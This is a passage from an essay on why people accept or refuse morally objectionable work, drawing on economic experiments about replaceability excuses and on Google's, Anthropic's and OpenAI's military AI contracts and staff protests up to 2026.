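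Other experiments have tested whether people behave worse when they can share the blame or tell themselves that someone else would do the same. In the best known, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered people money to let a mouse die. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) describe the experiment in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would have killed them unless participants saved them. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took 10 euros and let the mouse die. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed, the mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72.2 per cent of the 36 sellers showed they would accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction lowers moral values.

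Bartling and colleagues noticed that the people who decided alone had done so once, while the bargainers had ten rounds. They tested both deciding alone and bargaining, each with one round and with ten, using a different harm. Participants who took the money, up to 20 francs, prevented a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate. The table shows how many participants would take 10 francs or less.

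| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repeating the decision raised the figures, but bargaining had no clear effect. The ten-round figures use each person's lowest price in any round, which makes people look less scrupulous. If we use each person's median price instead, the figure is about 57 per cent both for those who decided alone and for those who bargained, still well above the one-round results.

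Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 57 changed their price at least once. Fifty-one of those 57 would take 10 francs or less in some round, but only 24 would do so in every round. A single decision would have made the others' limits look more precise than they were.

### When someone else would do it

A seller who refused to bargain saved the mouse, so these experiments don't test what people do when refusing changes nothing. Falk and Szech came closer to testing this in a 2014 study of responsibility. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that almost a third of participants in that study paid to feel less decisive in bringing about a morally questionable result. Someone who cared only about the result would not pay for that feeling. People who do may want to avoid being the one responsible, or want an excuse.

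Ziegler and colleagues directly tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In their markets, five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and every trade cancelled a donation of about 1.50 euros to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version each person could make one trade per round, and in another they could make three. In both, a person who refused to trade could reduce the number of trades. In the third version, any trader could serve the whole market, so if one person refused a trade, someone else could make it.

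Some trades earned people almost nothing but still cost UNICEF a donation. Sixteen per cent of people tried to make such trades in the one-trade market, 32 per cent in the three-trade market, and 83 per cent in the market where everyone was replaceable. The volume of trade in that last market was about what economists would predict if nobody cared about the vaccines.

If we assume that the people in the three markets were alike, and that being replaceable never made anyone less willing to trade, we can use these figures to estimate roughly how many people have each motive. Comparing the three-trade market with the unlimited one suggests that about 32 in 100 people would make these trades whether or not they were replaceable, 17 would refuse either way, and 51 would trade only if someone else could do it instead. Comparing the one-trade market with the unlimited one gives 16, 17 and 67. In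 both estimates, far more people respond to replaceability than refuse regardless.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few greedy traders, whom nobody could stop, had done most of the damage. They grouped people with close to average scruples together and told them so, and these people traded just as much. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, the version published in 2024, the researchers also chose which results from earlier sessions to show people. People traded more when these results led them to believe that more of the others were trading.

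People rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they had not come to think of it as acceptable. The ratings don't prove that the traders were making excuses, because the researchers rewarded people for matching each other's ratings. A trader could privately think her own trades harmless and still report that others would disapprove. Traders in the larger markets also came to underestimate how much the typical participant had valued the donations when deciding alone. An engineer who sees colleagues accept military work might make the same mistake and conclude that none of them mind it.

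*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reports contrary evidence. In their experiments, people could take a selfish action that a competitor might take if they didn't. This possibility made people more selfish only where no social norm condemned the action. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious, writing that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse that someone else would do it. The traders Ziegler and colleagues studied recognised a norm and broke it anyway, so disapproval evidently doesn't always stop people from reasoning this way.

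### Reputation, confusion, students and small sums

Some of the people who refused the harmful gun job may have been worried about how they looked. As in the first study, everyone in a group saw photographs of the others and who had done the gun jobs, though not who had given up money to reduce the harm. The experiment doesn't separate this worry from a private wish to keep out of wrongdoing. The difference matters for the integrity view, because George the chemist would have a much weaker case if he only feared what his friends would say. Worry about appearances doesn't support the view that people refuse harmful work to reduce harm, since refusing for that reason didn't reduce any harm.

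Some participants may have refused the job because they misunderstood the rules. Before starting, they had to answer questions about the market and then about the job, and after every round the screen showed the total amount moved. If confusion explained the refusals, honest people should have offered to do the job more often as they learned, but the difference between them and the liars lasted all 12 rounds. Participants who understood the rules could still have refused out of habit, since turning down bad work outside a laboratory usually does prevent some of it.

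Schneider and colleagues and Bartling and colleagues relied mainly on students, who may have stronger ideals or fewer bills than older workers. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested the replacement excuse on 2,414 people representative of the German population. In one question, participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost 25 euros more and emitted 156 kilograms less carbon dioxide. Some participants also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. The researchers picked a fifth of participants at random and carried out one choice from each. They paid participants who had chosen the cheaper option the difference in price, and funded an equivalent cut in emissions for those who had chosen the greener one.

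The excuse made people choose the more polluting option more often, especially for travel and clothing. Holzmann (2026) reports that it also made selfish choices seem more common and more acceptable. The excuse was false about the real consequences, because a participant who chose the train would fund an emissions cut that no other passenger could undo. It still seems to have influenced people, although they may just have been thinking about the imaginary flight. The German study suggests that the excuse isn't limited to students, but it has no equivalent of the workers who turned down the gun job.

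The small sums are a more serious problem. In the last rounds, someone who did a second harmless job instead of a gun job gave up about 0.45 francs, which doesn't show what people would do for a salary. The harm was also small, since the researchers ended up giving 218 francs to the NRA and 264 to Everytown. People who care about outcomes have almost no reason to act when so little depends on their choice, but choosing a lie about dead children may feel bad however small the sums are. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much people care about taking part compared with how much they care about outcomes. Participants who avoided the gun job might have taken it if they could have saved nineteen people, as Jim the botanist could.

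### Why a common motive can still be a mistake

The experiments are evidence about what motivates people, but a common motive can still be a bad reason. Four out of five honest participants would do the harmful gun job, but that doesn't make it permissible to spread a lie because somebody else would. Nor do the refusals show that anyone ought to have refused. Glover and Kutz could disagree about these choices in a way that more participants would not settle. Glover could point out that each refusal left the NRA slightly better off and the refuser with a clearer conscience. Kutz could reply that the people who chose the lie took part in spreading it, whatever a computer would have done in their place.

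The good a motive does depends partly on how common it is. Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of gun jobs, so refusals could only raise the wage. An ordinary employer would hire fewer people at a higher wage, so refusals would also reduce the harm, even if the workers cared only about their own part in it. Caring about outcomes can fail to prevent harm in the same circumstances. Most people in Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market held back much less than they would have if their own refusal had counted, and UNICEF lost nearly as many donations as it would have if all the traders had been selfish. One seller's refusal could not have prevented this, because the other four could supply every buyer. All five would have had to refuse, including those who believed that refusing was pointless.

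## Google's military contracts and its staff, 2018 to 2026

The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market could have protected UNICEF's donations only by refusing together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected together to a military project, and the company gave it up. Google then put limits on its military work in writing, and several of its leading researchers signed a pledge of their own. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. This case is one of the better tests of limits set in advance, because the promises and much of what happened when they became hard to keep are on record.

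### Maven and the promises of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement and several resigned. Managers defended the contract at first, then decided not to renew it.

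The protesters did not all have the same objection. Fortune (2018) reported on a wider petition to Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon from technology workers who wanted to limit what such companies did and thought they "should not be in the business of war". Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and helped to organise later protests there, described people who did not want to take part themselves. She told Fortune that people were beginning to say, "I don't want to be complicit in this."

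By the end of 2018, three commitments covered some or all of Google's AI. The first dated from Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Turner reports in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has said the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2018, after Maven, Google published AI principles with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals.

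| Commitment | What it ruled out | Would the 2026 contract break it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale agreement, 2014 | Military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Yes, if the agreement still applied |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms | Depends on the use, but Google had dropped these bans by then |
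| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Taking part in, or supporting, the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons | Disputed |

The principles had some force at first. Turner credits them with Google's decision in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

### How Google loosened its limits

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel's government with data centres and cloud services. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Those terms left Google little power to enforce a limit on use, whatever its principles said. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Training documents leaked in 2022 showed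 that Israel's Ministry of Defence could use Google's face-detection and object-tracking tools.

According to TIME, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts, because they believed that selling AI to armies at war broke the company's own rules.

In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. When an interviewer later asked him whether he had compromised, he said no. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. He also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." In his view, the fundamental principle had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

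Turner replies that this is not a principle, because he understands a principle as something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it when the benefits look large. Philosophers have the same disagreement about whether a large enough benefit can justify giving up a commitment. Hassabis treated the 2018 bans as a judgement about benefits and harms that Google could revise when circumstances changed, while Turner thought they mattered because they would hold when someone wanted to revise them. Hassabis may be right about the state of the world, and anyone who calls his reasons moral disengagement still has to show that they are false. But his statement that nothing had changed is accurate only about the part of the document that weighed benefits against harms, because the 2025 version no longer listed things Google would not do.

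### The contract of April 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. At Google, about 250 people in DeepMind and other research teams signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. In late April, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified work. Google signed with the Pentagon hours after that letter became public, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 that night.

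The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Lawyers who spoke to Nolan said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, takes this to mean that Google must remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

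Google defended the deal in a memo to staff, saying that it "proudly" works with the US military. Managers also described the deal as access to commercial models through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model. They called this a responsible way to support national security and said the terms were standard in the industry. Several competitors had signed similar contracts. Turner thinks the word "API" is misleading because it implies that Google can see the requests. He guesses that the model runs on isolated military servers and sends nothing back to Google. He has no inside knowledge of the installation, but classified networks are normally cut off from commercial ones.

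A limit on harm works only if somebody knows what the product is for. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So reviewers could apparently still stop a project whose purpose was stated. Under the April contract there is no particular project to review, because the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google when it uses the model to pick a target.

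The same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether those who signed the 2018 pledge have broken it by staying. They could argue that selling a general-purpose model is not support for autonomous weapons, particularly when the contract discourages that use. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility." Lepora and Goodin would probably agree, since they hold people responsible for what they could and should have found out. Nobody outside the classified network can say whether the Pentagon has used Google's model in an autonomous weapon.

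### Three people who resigned

Turner, who researched AI safety at DeepMind, had no objection to Google working with lawful governments of either party, and he didn't think a ban on classified contracts was the right line. The contract language he drafted would have allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work. It ruled out choosing and attacking targets without human control of each attack, and using AI for bulk profiling of people not already identified as subjects of an investigation.

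Turner's campaign began after federal immigration officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in January 2026 and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He emailed the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud, and none replied. When the Pentagon contract became more urgent, he posted arguments in a DeepMind discussion channel, where one message drew more than 125 hearts, and used those reactions to find people to sign the petition to Dean. He spent holiday days writing a 25-page proposal for a seven-person review body that would advise on military contracts and report to the chief scientist. Dean did not take up the idea of leading it. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their juniors, who seemed keen, and then stopped answering.

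He describes the end of his time at Google in words that recall Frankfurt's example of a mother who cannot give up her child: "When Google signed, I just couldn't do any more work. My brain said 'no.'" But he had begun to consider leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign and also wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. He thinks he would have stayed a few more months without the deal, so the contract affected the timing of his departure at least as much as the decision to leave.

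Turner left on 9 June without another job lined up. Researchers who quit a leading AI company often receive a large bonus from another, but he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and did not seek offers from competitors. He therefore gave up both his salary and the pay he could have had elsewhere.

René Mayrhofer worked much further from the model. He joined Google in 2017 to direct security for Android, its phone software, a job almost the same as that of the phone-security engineer at the imaginary company Orrin. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (Mayrhofer, 2026), he writes that Google was a different company then and that the offer was "impossible to refuse", even though he and his family had qualms about the American government of the day. TechSpot describes him as a self-declared pacifist who objected that Google had abandoned moral principles it had repeatedly reaffirmed.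 eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he also complained that Google had retreated from its environmental commitments, so the Pentagon contract was one of several grievances.

Resigning probably left Mayrhofer at less risk than Turner. Google Research's page *Rene Mayrhofer* lists an academic post at a university in Linz, Austria, alongside his role at the company. That post gave him a good alternative, in the terms of the economists' formula.

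Sofia Liguori knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined DeepMind. She recognised her limit while on maternity leave, watching the war in Gaza. Breese reports that when Liguori returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues, asking how they could do "AI for good" without even talking about Nimbus, and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", under a policy against aggressive language. She signed the April letter to Pichai as well.

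Liguori's own team looked for beneficial uses of AI. She now calls her work on power grids "building the nice face of the devil". The phrase suggests that harmless work can contribute to a wrong by improving a company's image. If admirable projects make a company look good, they may help it recruit and deflect criticism of its other contracts. The accounts of complicity leave this out when they measure distance from the weapon. Liguori's team made nothing for an army, but on this view it made it easier to work for a company that did.

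She says she was always prepared for Google to fire her. She worried more that it might sue her, because staff had signed a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. In early November 2026, after she had spoken out anyway, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against former workers who criticised it.

The three would probably disagree about which contracts Google should accept. Turner would have supported many military uses that a pacifist would refuse, and Liguori came to think that racing to deploy general-purpose AI was itself a mistake. But Turner and Liguori both put their objections in writing while they still had their jobs, in her case more than a year before she resigned. This is good evidence that they did not invent their reasons afterwards to explain a career move.

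### Those who stayed

Hassabis has given the fullest defence of staying, though he was explaining DeepMind's place inside Google, not the Pentagon contract. He once tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure so that its safety would not depend on trusting Google's managers. The attempt failed, and he told his biographer that he had come to see it as a mistake. He thought a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that people who write rules years ahead would probably set the wrong limits. He decided to earn trust instead, so that he would be included when safety questions came up. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him telling staff that he wanted time for "the big picture".

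His point about rules is a serious objection to any limit set in advance. Google wrote its 2018 principles without anticipating a general-purpose model that could serve a hospital and an air force at once. Turner answers that a person involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and is also influenced by shares, friendships and pride in the company. He asks what Hassabis's involvement has achieved, given that the contract contains no binding protection, but concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this. Defences of reform from inside usually face this difficulty, because an ineffective reformer can claim as easily as a successful one that things would have been worse without them.

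Less senior staff gave more modest reasons for staying. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan wanted to use "the little leverage that exists" to press managers for more transparency. Another, Andreas Kirsch, was still working there when he told reporters under his own name that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal. His statement shows that an employee who stays can object more openly than many who leave.

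In March 2026, Jeff Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, while Google stayed publicly silent. Turner wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he would resign if Google signed the military contract. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never did, but calls this a guess. Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway.

In August Dean left after 27 years to found a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. Ernicke reports in *Google verliert KI-Urgesteine* that the new company will use AI to automate research and that Google will keep some connection with it. Dean says that Pichai tried over several meetings to keep the group, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. No public evidence links his departure to the contract. Turner acknowledges this but says that Dean "honored his 2018 pledge" by leaving. If the pledge is only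 a promise not to take part, a person can keep it by leaving for any reason, including a better job. Calhoun's account of integrity requires people to stand by their judgement in front of others, so on that account the reason for leaving would matter.

### Who is missing from the record

When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of one other person who had left over the deal. Liguori brings the total to three. Even if all three signed the April letter, they would be about one in every 200 signatories. This does not show that the others' objections were insincere, since some may have left quietly, and others may be waiting for shares or trying to change the company from inside.

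People who resign publicly also differ from their colleagues in ways unrelated to conscience. They can afford to lose the income and are willing to face reporters and risk a lawsuit. Zora, who had organised protests since Maven and whom Google fired, mentions in the farewell letter *GBye From Zora* having enough savings not to need work immediately. Somebody like Grace, whose visa depends on her employer, is much less likely to write such a letter. Employees who approve of military work are missing too, because they have no reason to resign or explain themselves. Public resignations can therefore show what some people's limits are and what they will give up to keep them, but not how common such limits are at Google.

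### A right to refuse

In May 2026 some DeepMind staff in Britain tried to make it easier to refuse work they objected to. They asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 people tied to its London office. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 per cent of voters backed the move. Only CWU members at DeepMind voted, so the figure is weak evidence of what other staff thought. The workers wanted Google to end the American and Israeli armies' use of its AI, restore the 2018 ban on weapons and surveillance work, and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

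Google replied that the process was at an early stage and that there had been no vote to unionise. In their letter, the workers had given the company ten working days to agree to recognition or mediation before they began a formal legal process. There had been no public announcement of recognition by early December 2026.

A right to refuse would help people whose limit is on how closely their own work contributes to harm. Someone like Orrin's targeting engineer could ask for other work and keep her salary, her shares and her visa. Farid and Grace, who stayed at their company because they would have lost too much by leaving, could act on their objections. Refusals would also be better evidence of what people believe, because employees would no longer have to be rich or easily re-employed to decline a project.

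The right would do much less for a researcher who improves the general model, because that work has no military part to decline. The anonymous researcher who stayed at DeepMind complained that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. To avoid contributing, the researcher would have to stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model, but improving it is the job of many people at DeepMind. According to the CWU, the wider campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing that work.

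An individual right to refuse also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to change the outcome, because the company could give the project to a colleague. It might even weaken a protest. Suppose 30 of a team's 100 engineers would leave over a contract. If Google can move them to other projects, it keeps all 100 and the contract goes ahead. Without the right to refuse, it has to choose between the contract and the 30 engineers. The union's other demands concern what the company does, so they would address that problem if Google ever accepted them.

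### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The simplest explanation is that fewer people protested. Thousands signed in 2018, while the 2026 letter had about 1,000 names by early May. The lower number may partly reflect the fact that Google never told its staff it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. The anonymous researcher said that some staff had not heard of the letter. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She saw these changes largely from outside, but Liguori's deleted posts are consistent with her account.

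Employees had also lost bargaining power. Several told Nolan that layoffs and spending on AI had weakened it, and some thought automation would weaken it further. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that from June 2026 Google offered staff in five more countries money to leave. Threatening to resign puts little pressure on a company that is paying people to go, at least if they do the kind of work it wants less of.

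Turner planned his campaign around this. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive most of the progress in AI. He thought ten of them might be enough, or Dean alone. He also saw that a larger group would be fragile, because Pichai could offer some members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could achieve anything, and the protest would break up. As far as anyone knows, no group of senior staff told Pichai they would leave together, so the plan was never properly tested.

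Competition only partly explains why Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Google could argue that the Pentagon would get AI anyway, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had accepted the same terms. But in 2018 researchers complained in an open letter against Maven that Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts, and Google still withdrew. The penalty for refusing had changed by 2026. After what happened to Anthropic, Google's managers had reason to fear that refusing would put other government business at risk. The 2026 contract also covered the company's most important product, whereas leaving Maven only required Google to let one project end.

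The threat cannot fully explain what happened, because Google removed its ban on weapons work almost a year before the Pentagon set its deadline. The fairest reading is that Google's staff could do the company less harm than in 2018, while the government could do it more. Two cases are too few to show which change was decisive. One DeepMind researcher similarly described staff leverage as making controversial projects more trouble than they are worth.

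In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after employees protested in 2018, and might give in to such pressure again. The brief supporting Anthropic added to their doubts. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed it, and Dean was among those he approached.

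## Other engineers who accepted or refused defence work

Scientists and engineers were refusing military work long before Google's staff protested against Maven. Soon after the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company developing guided missiles asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a paper he had written for the American government during the war. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He did not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless people, and he thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it.

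Wiener knew that the company could get the paper from the government, and called his protest "pro forma". Refusing to hand it over kept him out of the project but hardly slowed it. He also wrote that he did not expect to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse. This could have had more effect, because nobody else could supply work he had kept to himself.

Wiener refused partly because he believed that guided missiles could only ever kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. Some missiles can now hit a single vehicle, and people who build weapons often give accuracy as a reason for doing so. An engineer with Wiener's principles might therefore accept some missile work that Wiener turned down.

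The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb. That removed Rotblat's reason for joining, and he asked to leave. The chief of intelligence made him promise not to discuss his motives, and the official explanation for his departure, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, hid his moral objection.

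Rotblat also asked his colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared that leaving would hurt their careers. If Rotblat remembered them correctly, this last group went past their own limit, unlike those who believed they were doing right because the bomb would save lives. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

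In 1985, the Pentagon invited David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent years on software for military aircraft, to join a panel that paid $1,000 a day. The panel was to advise on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas resigned within weeks. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained that the software would have to work in its first real use, against targets whose behaviour nobody could know beforehand. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions or correct it during a battle, so no one could ever trust it. He stressed that he did not object to weapons development in general.

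Two years later Parnas gave a fuller account of his limits in an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987). He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. He no longer wanted contracts from the American military, which he thought was not a force for security. He might, however, help a smaller democracy defend itself. To his surprise, he had kept his existing military contracts after speaking out. Scientists who knew that Reagan's system could not be built had told him, "it is good for my laboratory".

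According to Parnas, those scientists took money for something they didn't believe in. His account, like much of the evidence that people cross their own limits, comes from someone who refused. The scientists might have said that the money paid for useful research whatever happened to the missile shield.

### The case for doing the work

Many people who build weapons or military software think that they are doing something good, and some think that engineers who refuse are the ones who need an excuse. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, argue in their book *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their success possible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also believes that democracies need AI to defend themselves and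 to defeat their "autocratic adversaries", as he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

This is a good argument against anyone who relies on an army for protection but thinks nobody decent should equip it. If it is right for a country to have air defences, it must be right for somebody to build them. But it doesn't justify every contract with every government. Parnas accepted that force is sometimes necessary and still refused to work for the United States, because he expected it to misuse even reasonable weapons.

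Defenders also say that better technology can spare lives. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the real choice was between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that there was nothing morally superior about a landmine that cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank. Parnas similarly approved of developing weapons precise enough to hit armed forces without hurting anyone else.

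Whether more precise weapons save lives overall depends on how armies respond to them. Suppose an air force carries out ten strikes that each kill five bystanders, for a total of 50 deaths. A more precise weapon that kills one bystander per strike would reduce the total to ten. But commanders might approve more strikes if each one killed fewer people, and 60 strikes with the new weapon would kill 60 bystanders. An engineer who works on targeting to protect civilians therefore needs to know how her customer chooses targets as well as how accurately it hits them.

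Another argument is that elected governments, not companies or their engineers, should decide how to use force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Engineers have no mandate from voters, and few of them know much about war. If each supplier could impose its own foreign policy, an army might find its equipment unusable in a crisis.

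A government has the right to decide what its army does, but that doesn't automatically entitle it to a particular person's labour. Outside conscription, a chemist may refuse to make a lawful weapon, just as a doctor may refuse to join the army. The argument against refusing is stronger when one supplier is so far ahead that its refusal works as a veto, and by 2026 the Pentagon depended heavily on one AI company.

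Finally, defenders warn that a refusal may leave power in worse hands. They may mean that another contractor will do the same work less carefully (the replaceability argument) or that a hostile country will gain an advantage. Parnas took the second danger seriously, agreeing with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons could sometimes put the world "in the hands of its worst enemies", and he would not rule out weapons work in future. This danger depends on whether so many capable people refuse that their country becomes weaker than its enemies, not on who fills one engineer's post.

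Karp, Luckey and Amodei lead companies that sell to the military, so they have a financial interest in persuading people. Their arguments could still be sound, and anyone who accepts them can take a defence job without giving up a principle.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic accepted much of this case but refused part of the work. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. When the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "any lawful use", Amodei would not give up two exceptions that he said had always applied.

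One was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that it was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal, because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The other exception was fully autonomous weapons. Amodei thought that they might prove vital to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Better technology could therefore remove his objection to the weapons but not to the surveillance.

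Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, DW reported. Both sides publicly disowned these uses, but they disagreed about whether a private company should be able to rule them out by contract or whether the law was enough. Claude was already helping to plan military operations, so a pacifist would have considered this a narrow disagreement.

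The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had invoked two laws, and courts have disagreed about the results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

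A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. The dissenting judge thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage a product, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

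The military had meanwhile found other suppliers. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Smaller companies benefited too. EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a contract with the Space Force, then signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. In *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026), EdgeRunner's chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said he could not prove the dispute had helped but had "a sneaky suspicion it did".

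Anthropic's refusal clearly did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented either of the two uses, because the Pentagon denies wanting them and its systems are secret. The refusal is also poor evidence about Anthropic's employees. Some may have been ready to resign if Amodei had given in, and others may have thought he was wrong to hold out, but because he refused, none of them had to choose.

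### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Altman had just said his company shared Anthropic's limits, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI added a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores, and argued that its contract protected all three better than Anthropic's had.

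| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data the government buys |
| Autonomous weapons | None without a human in control until models are reliable enough | The model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control |
| Permission for other uses | Broad, with the two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
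| Main safeguard | Exceptions in the contract | OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on it, and keeps staff with security clearances involved |

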